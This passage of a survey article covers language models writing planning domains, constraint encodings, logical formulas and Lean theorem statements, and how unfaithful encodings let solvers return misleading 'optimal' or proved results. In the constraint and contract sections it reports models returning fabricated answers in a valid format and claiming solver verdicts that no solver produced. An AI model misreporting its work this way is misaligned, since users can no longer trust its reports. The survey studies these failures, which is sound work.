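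In the paper's headline result, GPT-5-mini, with both kinds of feedback and search, wrote a perfect domain at least once for each of the eight tasks. The model can therefore write these domains, but someone without a reference couldn't tell which attempt was perfect. The best combination overall, GPT-5-nano with plan feedback and search, produced 46 perfect domains in 160 trials. The models tested are small or older, and stronger ones might do much better, as they did with problem files.

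All of this feedback came from a correct domain file, which isn't available when the task is to write one. Landmarks may still be useful, because a person can supply them without reading PDDL. For example, a laboratory manager can say that every plan must include switching off the alarm.

### Both files and no expert

More recent systems try to do without the expert. Oswald and colleagues describe a 2025 pipeline by Sukai Huang and colleagues in which a language model writes several versions of each action and a program that compares the meanings of sentences filters them. PDDLCoder, the system from Laule and colleagues' paper, works more like a coding assistant, with a language model that creates and edits the two files and decides when to run a syntax checker or a planner.

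A second call to a language model can also review the plan. The model gets the English description and the plan, but not the PDDL, and checks for steps that wouldn't work in reality. Leaving out the PDDL seems sensible, because a model that has just processed an enter-lab action with no alarm precondition may treat the omission as intentional.

Laule and colleagues tested PDDLCoder on NL-pddlgym, their own benchmark of 711 problems in 23 domains. The descriptions give the action names, objects, starting situation and goal, but the system has to infer the actions' preconditions and effects. A simulator that the system never sees then executes the plan, and the attempt succeeds only if every action is possible and the goal holds at the end.

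The researchers ran the test on 106 problems from four domains, using the language model DeepSeek v4 Flash throughout. For comparison, they adapted two earlier systems: NL2Plan, which follows a fixed series of steps, and VML_PDDL, which writes several candidate domains and picks one. They also asked the language model to reason step by step and write the plan directly.

| Method | Invalid files | No plan found | Plan failed | Plan worked |
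|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDDLCoder | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 (89.6%) |
| PDDLCoder without plan review | 3 | 2 | 28 | 73 (68.9%) |
| NL2Plan | 34 | 5 | 19 | 48 (45.3%) |
| VML_PDDL | 52 | 4 | 13 | 37 (34.9%) |
| Direct planning | – | – | 27 | 79 (74.5%) |

The "plan failed" column counts cases like the laboratory, where the files were valid and the planner solved them, but the plan didn't work. This happened with 9 of the 104 problems for which PDDLCoder found a plan, and with 28 of 101 without plan review. Much of the difference came from a domain in which a robot arm sorts colored rings onto pegs. Language models often tried to move a ring from underneath another one, which suggests that they had left out the precondition that nothing may be on top. With plan review, success in this domain rose from 40% to 93%.

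The quality of the review depends on the language model that does it. With Google's Gemma 4 31B in place of DeepSeek, 31 of 96 plans failed in the simulator, and with Qwen 3.6 35B, 49 of 60 failed. The planner would have given a user the same assurance about these plans as about the good ones.

Two features of the test may inflate PDDLCoder's results. First, DeepSeek v4 Flash also wrote most of the problem descriptions, from examples by the researchers, so their wording may suit it. Second, a working plan doesn't prove that the domain is faithful to the original. For example, a domain without the alarm precondition passes whenever the alarm is off. The researchers say the benchmark tests whether plans work, not whether the generated PDDL means the same as the original.

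### Critics in place of a planner

LLM-Modulo, the framework that Kambhampati and colleagues propose, lets the language model suggest plans and relies on other programs to reject the bad ones. It works as a loop:

1. The user describes the problem, and the language model helps to fill in missing details.
2. The language model proposes a candidate plan.
3. The language model rewrites the plan in whatever format each critic needs.
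4. The critics check it. "Hard" critics test correctness, including whether each action's preconditions hold and whether the plan stays within its time and resources. "Soft" critics judge style or preferences and may themselves be language models.
5. If a hard critic objects, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt, and the language model tries again from step 2.
6. If all the hard critics approve, the plan goes to the user or to the program that will carry it out.

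With the plan validator VAL critiquing its plans, GPT-4 solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and 70% of problems in a delivery domain. On its own, with one example in the prompt, it had solved 34% and 14%. VAL's feedback helped far less on block-stacking problems with disguised names for the actions and objects. GPT-4 solved about 10% of these because it rarely proposed a plausible plan for VAL to correct.

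The authors say that the framework inherits its soundness from the hard critics. A planning critic such as VAL is sound only relative to a domain file, and they expect language models to help write those files, citing Guan and colleagues' system. If the file lacks the alarm precondition, "enter-lab" passes step 4 on the first round. Language models may also supply other critics. In a travel-planning test, with light human supervision, they listed the kinds of critic the task needed and wrote working code for several. Omitting a kind of critic from that list would have the same effect as omitting a precondition, because nothing would check for the fault.

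Kambhampati and colleagues have experts help produce the domain model once per domain and users help complete the specification once per problem. They keep people out of the loop between steps 2 and 5 because checking every candidate would take too much time, and because a person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be doing the planning without realizing it. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the expert's one reading of the domain file, and any mistake the expert misses will affect every later plan.

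### Whether language models should only formalize

Many researchers have concluded that language models should write encodings and leave all planning to solvers, and the early evidence for this view was strong. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 produced a working plan in only about 12% of cases on average across their domains. It did even worse when the names of actions and objects were disguised, although names don't affect an ordinary planner. The researchers took this drop as a sign that GPT-4 was matching patterns rather than working out the consequences of actions.

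Newer language models plan much better than older ones. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave several models 600 block puzzles with disguised names and asked for plans directly. GPT-4o solved none and GPT-5.2 solved 6%, but Claude 4.6 solved 61% and GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, solved 82%. Some of the improvement could come from familiarity, because puzzles of this kind have been public since 2023. Still, the unqualified claim that language models can't plan no longer fits the results, and stronger models have come out since.

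In the same experiment, the fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B wrote problem files for a planner and reached 87% on the disguised puzzles. It reached 78% on a delivery domain, against 57% for the best direct planner, and both reached 99% on an air-travel domain. The model kept up with far larger ones, but it had a correct domain file, an external planner, up to five rounds of repair and training on the benchmark that supplied two of the three domains. The result therefore doesn't show that a given language model does better as an encoder than as a planner.

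PDDLCoder's results are better evidence on that question, because the same model, DeepSeek v4 Flash, was tested as both an encoder and a direct planner. It solved 95 problems as an encoder and 79 as a direct planner. The direct planner solved no problem with more than 100 objects, while PDDLCoder solved even the largest one tested, though it generated more than four times as much text per problem. Formalizing helped when the language model could test and revise its files. The two older encoding systems did worse than direct planning because their rigid pipelines left the model stuck with its early mistakes.

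Encoders also struggle when a request departs from the textbook version of a domain. *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (Huang, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) added one sentence to standard planning problems, such as a rule that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow block immediately afterwards. This roughly halved performance across four reasoning models and four formal languages, both when the models planned directly and when they formalized the problem.

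The red-block rule shows why a short sentence can be hard to encode. Basic PDDL cannot express "immediately afterwards", so the encoder has to invent a fact, perhaps "yellow-is-next", which becomes true when the robot puts down the red block. Every action except picking up the yellow block then needs a precondition that "yellow-is-next" is false. The goal must also require it to be false, or the plan could end before the robot has moved the yellow block. If the encoder misses one of these additions, the planner may find a shorter plan that breaks the rule.

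Kambhampati and colleagues object to the formalize-only view for a different reason. They consider translation a "severely limited role" for language models, since PDDL can't express everything people care about and a planner may not be able to search a very large problem. Critics are easier to combine, and some can be simulators or human specialists. This argument has grown stronger as language models have improved at proposing plans. The case for formalizing now rests less on accuracy with small problems than on large problems and on being able to inspect a domain file once and reuse it.

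## Language models writing constraints and logical formulas

Many problems people give to solvers don't involve a sequence of actions. Drawing up a timetable means finding values that obey a set of rules, and checking a contract may mean working out whether one statement follows from another. For these problems, the language model writes constraints or logical formulas instead of PDDL, and a constraint solver, SMT solver or theorem prover then looks for the answer.

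### From a paragraph to an encoding

Suppose a shop has to deliver ten units. Sending a unit by the main road costs 5 and sending it past a school costs 3, but at most 2 units may go past the school. The manager wants the cheapest split. The encoder has to identify the variables, the constraints and the objective, which is the quantity to minimize or maximize. With m for units on the main road and s for units past the school, the encoding is:

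```
m and s are whole numbers, 0 or more
m + s = 10
s <= 2
minimize 5m + 3s
```

The solver returns m = 8 and s = 2, at a cost of 46. The first line came from common sense, since the manager never said that the numbers must be whole or can't be negative.

Puzzles usually don't need an objective. *Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) includes an example with five books on a shelf, where the blue book is to the right of the yellow one. Each book's position is a variable from 1 to 5, and the constraint is "blue_book > yellow_book".

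Three systems from 2023 set the pattern for later work. In Logic-LM, a language model translates a question into one of four formal languages, each with its own solver, and a fixed rule or a language model turns the result back into prose. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the SMT solver Z3 for problems from school arithmetic to logic puzzles. *LINC* (2023) translates text into first-order logic, which can express "for all" and "there exists", and passes the formulas to a theorem prover.

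The solver helped most on questions that needed many steps. On one set of deduction problems, Logic-LM's advantage over step-by-step reasoning in prose grew from 7% on questions that needed no inference to 39% on those that needed up to five steps. With the solver handling the inference, the difficulty was in translating the problems. On puzzles from the Law School Admission Test, only 33% of GPT-4's encodings ran, and 60% of those gave the right answer. Giving GPT-4 the solver's error messages so it could repair its encodings raised the share that ran to 40%, but accuracy among those fell slightly, to 59%. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-4 confused "below" with "above", a mistake that produces no error message.

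Ye and colleagues found a partial remedy. Their solver detects when the constraints contradict each other or allow more than one answer. For instance, x = y + 1 and x > 0 allow many values of x. A well-made puzzle has exactly one answer, so a second answer suggests that the encoder left something out, and SatLM can then decline to respond.

Later systems turned to optimization, where this warning is much less useful. The objective selects the best permitted answer, so a missing constraint may not cause visible ambiguity.

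### What happens without the limit

If the language model omits "s <= 2" from the delivery encoding, the solver returns a plan that sends all ten units past the school at a cost of 30. The solver correctly reports this plan as optimal for the encoding, but it sends five times the permitted number of units past the school. To a manager who looks only at the cost, it seems better than the correct plan.

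Since m = 10 − s, the cost is 50 − 2s. Each unit moved to the school road lowers the cost by 2, so the solver moves as many as the constraints allow. Similarly, the cheapest roster gave Dana every shift when the encoding had no rule about rest.

The same reasoning applies to any optimization problem. Omitting a rule either leaves the minimum objective value unchanged or lowers it. If the minimum is lower, every optimal plan for the new encoding must break the rule, because a plan that obeyed it would also have been available under the original encoding, which would then have had the same minimum.

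The rules people state are often of the second kind, because nobody needs to forbid an option that is also expensive. In the delivery problem, only the limit protects the children at the school. The objective contains no term for their safety, so without the limit the solver would accept any amount of extra traffic to save a little money.

An error in the other direction does less harm here. If the encoder misread the rule as a complete ban on the school road, the shop would pay 50 instead of 46.

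### Right answers from wrong encodings

Now suppose the school road costs 6 per unit instead of 3. All ten units go by the main road, at a cost of 50, whether or not the encoding contains the limit. A tester who compared this result with the known optimum would approve an encoding that omits the limit. If the school road's cost later fell to 3 per unit, that encoding would send all ten units by the school road.

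Researchers have usually judged optimization encodings by whether they reach the right optimal value. In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), specialists read 6,292 outputs that 13 language models had written for 484 problems. Each output contained a mathematical formulation and a program that implements it. Depending on the model, up to 31.1% of the outputs with the right optimal value still had an error in the formulation or the program.

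The specialists found faulty variables in 1,126 outputs, faulty constraints in 571 and faulty objectives in 92. A typical variable error allows fractions where only whole numbers make sense. In 675 outputs, the program didn't match the formulation. For example, a language model may write the constraint "s <= 2" correctly in the formulation and then leave it out of the program. A manager who checked only the formulas wouldn't notice the omission.

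### One hundred problems in three forms

The choice of formal language also affects how often the answer is right. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, tested this with CP-SynC-XL, a benchmark of 100 problems, such as scheduling bus drivers and choosing warehouse sites, each with different sets of data, for 4,577 instances in total. The language model writes one program per problem, and the program has up to 256 seconds for each instance. The published comparisons use the 2,565 instances that a reference solver settled within that time.

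The researchers asked for each program in three forms. The first was plain Python, in which the language model had to write the search itself. The second was Python with constraints passed to Google's solver OR-Tools. The third was MiniZinc, a language made for constraint problems, with the same solver doing the search. The table gives the share of instances solved correctly and, in brackets, the share of returned answers that were correct. The researchers call the second figure fidelity, although it measures whether the answers are correct rather than whether the encodings are.

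| Form | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 29% (61%) | 63% (81%) | 61% (86%) |
| Python with OR-Tools | 44% (84%) | 70% (89%) | 72% (88%) |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 30% (89%) | 52% (92%) | 54% (93%) |

Python with OR-Tools solved the most instances, but MiniZinc's answers were the most reliable. Both used the same solver, so the difference comes from the encodings. Language models have probably seen far more Python than MiniZinc, which would explain why they solved more instances with Python. MiniZinc checks types before it runs, so it rejects some faulty encodings instead of returning wrong answers. The DeepSeek figures are less certain than the others, because the paper's breakdown of errors lists about twice as many wrong OR-Tools answers as this table implies.

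Some of the plain Python programs returned a made-up answer in the right format when they couldn't solve a hard instance. GPT-5.3-Codex's program for packing squares into a larger one put all the squares in the same corner when there were too many to pack. DeepSeek-V3.2's program for a chessboard puzzle ended by returning an arbitrary path, under the comment "hope for the best".

Wang and colleagues then examined the wrong answers from OR-Tools. They read the encodings for the twelve problems with the most answers that broke the reference constraints, which covered 750 instances, or 90% of such answers. In every case the language model had mistranslated the description, and they found four causes:

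- **Dropped constraints (38%).** The language model encoded most of a long description but silently skipped one or two rules.
- **Output conventions (36%).** In a kidney-exchange problem, all three language models recorded an unmatched pair as matched with itself, and the checker rejected this.
- **The wrong template (16%).** In one problem, a buyer has to visit enough markets to get everything on a list. Two of the language models required a tour of every city, as in the better-known travelling salesman problem.
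- **Misread special values (10%).** GPT-5.3-Codex took a fuel cost of 0 to mean that there was no road, when it meant that the road was free.

The second cause arguably reflects a flaw in the benchmark as much as in the language models, since the descriptions often didn't state the convention. Dropped constraints account for 59% of the other cases.

A dropped constraint is also the hardest of these errors for a repair loop to fix. The encoding is consistent, so the solver reports "OPTIMAL" and there is no error message to send back. Adding a second language model may not help much either, because all three models failed on several of the problems.

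### Asking for a faster search

The same study also tested a second prompt that asked for an efficient search as well as a correct answer. Across the three forms, the median speed-up was only 3% to 12%. With GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of the figures in the table changed by more than 3.6 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3.2 did worse. With OR-Tools, the share of instances it solved fell from 44% to 37%, and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 84% to 68%.

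Accuracy on some problems changed much more than these averages. In the bus-driver problem, the goal is to cover all the work with as few shifts as possible, and the data include a lower bound on the number of shifts. In its faster version of the encoding, GPT-5.3-Codex assumed that this bound was achievable and asked only for a schedule with exactly that many shifts. On most instances no such schedule exists, and accuracy fell from 75% to 8%. In a puzzle about joining pairs of points with lines, it added so many constraints meant to help that the encoding grew from 40 lines to 156. On most instances the solver couldn't load the result in time, and accuracy fell from 100% to 0%.

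Unproven shortcuts like the one in the bus-driver problem remove correct answers, which is the opposite of what a dropped constraint does. Suppose the language model adds "m <= 7" to the delivery encoding on the assumption that the main road never needs to carry more. Only nine units can now go out, so the solver reports that there is no solution, and the manager at least knows that something is wrong. If the language model adds "s <= 1" instead, the solver returns a split of 9 and 1 at a cost of 48 and reports it as optimal. This plan is safe but too expensive, and nothing in the output shows that a cheaper one exists.

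Some shortcuts did help. For a puzzle in which a chess knight must visit every square and return to its start, GPT-5.3-Codex's program first found a tour with a rule of thumb, then fixed the solver's variables to match. Accuracy rose from 7% to 57%. Fixing the variables was safe because the tour was already a valid answer.

OR-Tools also accepts hints, suggested values that the solver can ignore. A bad hint can waste time, but it can't change which answers the encoding allows. Wang and colleagues recommend using language models mainly to formalize problems and checking any speed-up separately before relying on it.

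### Newer language models on larger problems

*FrontierOR* (2026) contains 180 tasks from published research on problems such as routing and scheduling, and a typical large instance has about 40,000 variables. The language model reads a prose description and writes a program, which may call the commercial solver Gurobi or use its own algorithm. A checker reviewed by human experts then tests whether the program's answer obeys every hard constraint.

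Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did best of the twelve language models tested. Its programs ran on 99% of the tasks but gave an answer that obeyed all the constraints on only 69% of the large instances. Unfaithful encodings explain only part of this gap, because a program that ran out of time also counted as a failure. Errors in the constraints, such as missing capacity limits, were the largest category for the older Claude Opus 4.6, at 39% of its labelled errors, while ordinary programming mistakes were the largest for Fable 5.

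On the 50 hardest tasks, the best starting programs obeyed the constraints on 65% of the held-out instances. Three systems raised this to between 89% and 96% by revising the programs in response to feedback from the checker, including messages about the constraints the programs had broken. A language model can evidently repair most such failures when it is told which rule its program broke. But the checker could provide this information only because people had already made sure that it contained the right rules.

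### Contract clauses, and results that no solver produced

Contracts are harder to encode than deliveries because they leave so much unstated. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) uses clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a statement that may or may not follow from it. As in any solver proof, the statement follows if its negation and the clause can't both be true. It contradicts the clause if the statement itself and the clause can't both be true. Otherwise, the right label is "neutral".

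The researchers reviewed 400 of the dataset's examples by this strict standard and changed 109 labels, 71 of them from "follows" to "neutral". One contract clause covers all information "regardless of the way or form in which it is disclosed". Most readers would conclude that spoken information may be confidential, but the formal proof needs an extra assumption that speech is one of these forms. In cases like this, whether an encoding is faithful depends on which background assumptions we count as part of the contract. Two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels.

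Five language models then classified the examples in several ways. In one, they answered directly from the text. In another, they translated the text into formulas, and Z3 determined the answer. In a third, the researchers asked each model to classify the formulas itself by running the solver. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 48%.

| Language model | Answer from the text | Language model's answer from the formulas | Z3's answer from the formulas |
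|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 83% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 64% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66% | 65% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65% | 69% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 59% | 42% |

The language models often gave a verdict as if it came from the solver when no solver had run, so the third column doesn't necessarily show that they are better at logic than Z3. The researchers call this "scope laundering". They identified it by running Z3 on the same formulas and finding cases where the result was "neutral" but the language model had reported that the statement followed or was contradicted. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B, though Qwen's rate fell to 28.6% when invalid inputs were excluded. The method appears to count only claims that disagreed with Z3's result, so it would miss an invented result that happened to be right.

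Some of these invented results matched the human label, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal the practice. Z3 can use only what the formulas contain. If the encoding has lost a connection between the clause and the statement, Z3 returns "neutral", while a language model may supply the connection from the ordinary meaning of the words. The user then mistakes a plausible and perhaps correct reading of the contract for a proof.

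Z3's low scores also reflect poor encodings. After three rounds of repair, 24% of DeepSeek-V3.2's outputs and 29% of Llama's were still unusable because the code didn't run or the premises contradicted each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no unusable outputs. Other encodings contained axioms with no basis in the contract.

To handle the missing assumptions, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues suggest that a solver could look for the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a "neutral" verdict. A lawyer could then accept or reject them. For the disclosure clause, the lawyer might have to decide whether speaking counts as disclosure.

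### The sentence the user reads

Even after a solver has run, a language model usually writes the final answer. Huang and Deng tested how well five small open language models report a verdict from Z3. Under neutral conditions, Llama 3.1 8B made four mistakes and the other four models made none. Reporting a simple result is therefore much easier for a language model than writing the encoding.

The results were much worse when deliberately misleading text appeared beside the verdict. The language models then often told the user the opposite of what the solver had proved. In many of these cases they quoted the verdict correctly but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so checking only the quotation would have missed the error. A warning in the prompt reduced these errors but did not eliminate them. The fixed rule avoids them because it does not rely on the language model to draw the conclusion.

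The experiment covered only yes-or-no answers. A timetable or delivery plan contains many numbers, and a summary can mislead by leaving some of them out. A fixed template can print the numbers exactly, but it can't produce advice on whether the manager should accept the plan.

The solver's guarantee therefore covers only the solving step, and an error in either translation can make the final answer wrong. Suppose that 90% of encodings lead to the right answer and 98% of translations of the solver's output back into ordinary language are accurate. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 88% of users receive an accurate report of the right answer. This figure assumes a perfect solver, so only better translations can raise it.

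Accurate reporting can't make up for a bad encoding either. If the encoding of the delivery problem omitted the limit for the school road, a template would print "0 by the main road, 10 past the school, cost 30, optimal", which is what the solver found. The manager will take "optimal" to describe the deliveries, but it applies only to the constraints in the encoding. If the template also listed those constraints in plain English, the manager could notice that the limit was missing.

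## Language models writing theorem statements and proofs

In mathematics, a language model can write a theorem statement, which is an encoding like a list of constraints, or it can write a proof of a statement that someone else supplied. Lean's kernel checks proofs strictly, but it accepts any well-formed statement, including one that differs from what the mathematician meant.

### Where the statement ends and the proof begins

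Here is a complete theorem in Lean:

```
theorem and_flip (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Everything before ":=" is the statement. P and Q are any two claims, h is the assumption that both are true, and "Q ∧ P" is the conclusion that Q and P are both true. The proof, on the second line, takes the two halves of h and joins them in the opposite order.

Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* how Lean checks a proof. Lean treats a statement as a type, like "whole number" in other programming languages, and a proof as an object of that type. People and language models usually build this object with tactics, small programs that each advance the proof by a step. Lean's kernel checks that the finished object has the right type. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted, though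 a bug in the kernel could.

If the encoder types the symbol for "or" instead of "and" in the conclusion, the conclusion becomes "Q or P". This also follows from h, so a language model will soon find a proof and the kernel will accept it.

An encoder can also write "sorry" in place of the proof. This makes the work easy to divide, because one person can publish a statement ending in "sorry" and any other person or program can try to replace that word with a proof.

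### Five versions of the extreme value theorem

The extreme value theorem says that a continuous function on a closed interval [a, b] reaches a highest value somewhere in the interval. A faithful Lean statement is:

```
theorem extreme_value (f : ℝ → ℝ) (a b : ℝ) (hab : a ≤ b)
    (hf : ContinuousOn f (Set.Icc a b)) :
    ∃ c ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∀ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, f x ≤ f c := by
  sorry
```

In Lean, "Set.Icc a b" means the closed interval from a to b, and hab and hf are labels for the two hypotheses. The conclusion is that the interval contains a point c such that f(x) is at most f(c) for every x in the interval.

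If the encoder leaves out hf, the theorem also covers discontinuous functions, which makes it false. For example, let f(x) = x for x below 1 and f(1) = 0. On the interval from 0 to 1, the values of f get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so f has no maximum there.

Leaving out hab is an easier mistake to make, because the prose omits the condition that a is at most b, which readers assume when they see "[a, b]". In Lean, the condition must be explicit, so this version is also false, because if a = 1 and b = 0, the interval is empty and contains no point c.

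Now suppose the encoder keeps both hypotheses but swaps "there is" and "for every" in the conclusion:

```
∀ x ∈ Set.Icc a b, ∃ c ∈ Set.Icc a b, f x ≤ f c
```

For every x, there must now be some c with f(x) at most f(c), and choosing c = x always works. The statement is therefore true of every function, continuous or not, and has a one-line proof.

| Version | True? | What a prover can do |
|---|---|---|
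| Faithful | Yes | Prove it |
| Without continuity (hf) | No | Disprove it |
| Without a ≤ b (hab) | No | Disprove it |
| "There is" and "for every" swapped | Yes, for every function | Prove it in one line |
| Conclusion says only that f stays below some number M | Yes | Prove it, with some work |

The last version is a proper theorem from the same textbook chapter, but it establishes only that the function is bounded above, not that it reaches a maximum. A reader who skims the statement could easily mistake it for the extreme value theorem, and couldn't tell the difference from the length of the proof.

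Omitting a hypothesis from a theorem makes the claim stronger, and often false, so missing lines have the opposite effect here from the one they had in planning. If a prover fails on the theorem or disproves it, the encoder has a reason to recheck the statement. Extra hypotheses and weaker conclusions are the mistakes that produce a misleading success.

In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) sampled 400 statements written by a strong autoformalization system. Four kinds of error, including reordered quantifiers ("there is" and "for every") and dropped hypotheses, accounted for 94% of the unfaithful statements that people identified. Mohammad and Sheikh propose an automatic test for such errors.

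### AlphaProof and its 80 million statements

Unfaithful statements do little harm in training. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems largely by practicing on statements a language model wrote.

The core of AlphaProof is a neural network with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards. It first learned from about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. To do more than imitate human proofs, it needed to attempt far more problems than people had formalized.

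The researchers therefore turned to autoformalization, which early researchers had treated as ordinary machine translation. In 2022, as Mohammad and Sheikh recount, Wu and colleagues showed that a general language model could do it competitively after seeing a few examples. For AlphaProof, Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini on human and synthetic translations. The model turned about 1 million prose problems into about 80 million Lean statements.

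AlphaProof then practiced on these statements by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error:

1. A scheduler picks a statement and decides at random whether the system should try to prove or disprove it.
2. The network reads the current hypotheses and goals, suggests tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs.
3. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and follows the most promising branches. Each tactic costs one point, which favors short proofs.
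4. If Lean accepts a proof or disproof, its steps become training material for the network.

This phase used about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days.

An unfaithful statement is still a well-defined problem, so Lean checks proofs of it correctly. The network learns to look for empty intervals from the version of the extreme value theorem without "a ≤ b", and it learns an easy step from the swapped version. Nobody relies on these results to learn about the original theorem, whereas a manager who asks for a delivery plan in prose will act on the answer.

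A bad translation mainly wastes computing time, and the scheduler limits that waste. According to the supplement to Hubert and colleagues' paper, the scheduler gave a weight of 1 to a problem classed as interesting, 0.1 to an undecided one, 0.001 to a fully proved one and 0 to a disproved one. It therefore dropped a false mistranslation once the system had disproved it. Very poor translations would still have hurt training, since a network that practices only on trivial or false statements won't learn much about hard ones.

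AlphaProof used the same idea on individual hard problems. It generated simplified, generalized and otherwise altered versions of a problem and trained on those before trying the original again. On past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students, it solved 33% with two minutes of search per problem on one chip and 44% with 12 hours. Training on variants raised the share to 58% and took 500 chip-days per problem. Only the formal statement of the original problem has to be faithful to an existing problem.

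### Why people wrote the olympiad statements

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that human experts wrote the Lean statements for the 2024 olympiad before any of the systems started work. AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after training for two to three days on variants of each, and a separate system solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

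A contest gives credit only for proving the statement it sets. The researchers tested their translator on fifty past problems from the IMO and fifty from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, puts its accuracy on the first attempt at 60%. If that rate applied to the contest and the errors were independent, the translator would have got all five statements right only about 8% of the time. The system could then have spent days proving a mistranslated statement, and Lean would have accepted the proof, whereas writing the five statements by hand took little time.

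A language model did supply one part of the statements, the answers. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, as in "find all functions such that...", and the Lean statement has to contain the answer before anyone can prove it. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. Using a language model here was safe because a wrong answer makes the statement false, and a false statement can't be proved.

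### Misstated conjectures

Provers have improved a great deal since 2024, and researchers now use them on open problems. When a prover reports success on an open problem, it may have solved it, or the formal statement may not match the problem.

The best evidence on how often statements are wrong comes from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind released in May 2025. According to the paper describing it, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the collection holds 7,559 Lean statements. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures, 2,923 are research results with known proofs in prose, and the rest are supporting statements such as tests. People wrote the early entries by hand. Most of the recent contributors have used AI tools, but a human reviewer who knows Lean and the relevant mathematics must approve each entry.

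Even so, contributors have corrected 291 unfaithful statements:

| Origin of the error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's grammar | 9 | Brackets in the wrong place |
| Lean's types and operations | 103 | Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0 |
| Misreading or omission in translation | 140 | A hypothesis in the prose is missing from the Lean statement |
| Unstated convention in the prose | 23 | The question is only about large enough numbers |
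| Wording that changed as people repeated it | 15 | "Exactly" in place of "at most" |
| Mathematical mistake in the source | 1 | A missing upper limit |

The first three rows, which make up 87% of the total, are errors in translating adequate prose. One such error was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. Lean gives every polynomial an infinite list of coefficients, all 0 beyond the highest power. Zero is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true.

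To find these errors, contributors prove simple facts about each new definition to check that it behaves as it should. Such tests and basic facts make up 36% of the collection. Reviewers also use language models to compare the Lean statements with their sources. AlphaProof regularly tries to prove or disprove every entry in the collection, and when people inspect its results, they mostly find misstatements.

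Even if few open conjectures are misstated, they can account for most of the ones a prover settles. Suppose 5 of every 100 have an error that makes them easy to settle, and the prover can settle 3% of the others. It will settle about eight, and five of those results will be about the wrong statement. This share grows as the correctly stated conjectures get harder. *Formal Conjectures* therefore requires a person to inspect any result on an open problem.

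Errors also remain in entries that have passed review. An audit of 100 statements drawn at random from the part of the collection that isn't open found 14 unfaithful ones, and the researchers treat this as a minimum. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended. Four were impossible to prove as stated. Only three were weaker than intended, the kind of error that can give a prover undeserved credit.

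### Erdős problems in the wrong reading

Many of the open conjectures come from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed problems throughout his career, often in a sentence or two. The mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogs them on a website with a discussion page for each.

Problem 728 concerns how far a + b can exceed n if a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)!, where n! means 1 × 2 × ... × n. In the website's version, a and b had to be at least some fraction of n, and the excess had to be more than a multiple of log n. Read literally, this has a trivial solution that Erdős can hardly have intended. If a = b = n, both products are n!n!, so one divides the other, and the excess is n, which is more than any fixed multiple of log n once n is large.

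Sothanaphan (2026) reports in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that Kevin Barreto announced a formal proof on January 4, 2026. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, produced the proof from an argument by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. It settled one reading of the problem, but nobody was sure this was the intended one. People on the discussion page counted it as a partial result and agreed on what the full problem should be. Barreto then asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument would extend to the full problem, and by January 6 Aristotle had proved that version.

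In the final theorem, a and b lie between εn and (1 − ε)n, which excludes the trivial solution, and the excess lies between any two chosen multiples of log n. Sothanaphan calls Problem 728 the first Erdős problem that mathematicians regard as fully solved by AI working autonomously. Lean had accepted both the earlier proof and the later one, so people had to decide which theorem answered the question. Because Erdős had left the question vague, they were partly choosing what it meant.

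Aristotle also proved Problem 124 from a statement in Formal Conjectures that mistakenly included an extra hypothesis. The proof happened not to use that hypothesis, so the result stood.

Problem 918 is about coloring an infinite graph, a network of points and lines, so that no line joins two points of the same color. In one of Erdős's papers, every subgraph of a certain size had to need at most ℵ₀ colors, the smallest infinite number. A later paper left out "at most", so each of these subgraphs had to need exactly ℵ₀ colors. No graph can meet that condition, because a subgraph can consist of points with no lines between them, which need only one color. Commenters on the website found this trivial solution. AlphaProof found another for the narrower kind of subgraph that Erdős had originally meant.

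Attempts to formalize Problem 978 showed that its wording omitted several necessary conditions, which the prose version now includes. Formalizing a problem can therefore improve the original statement, if someone reports the flaws to the people who maintain it.

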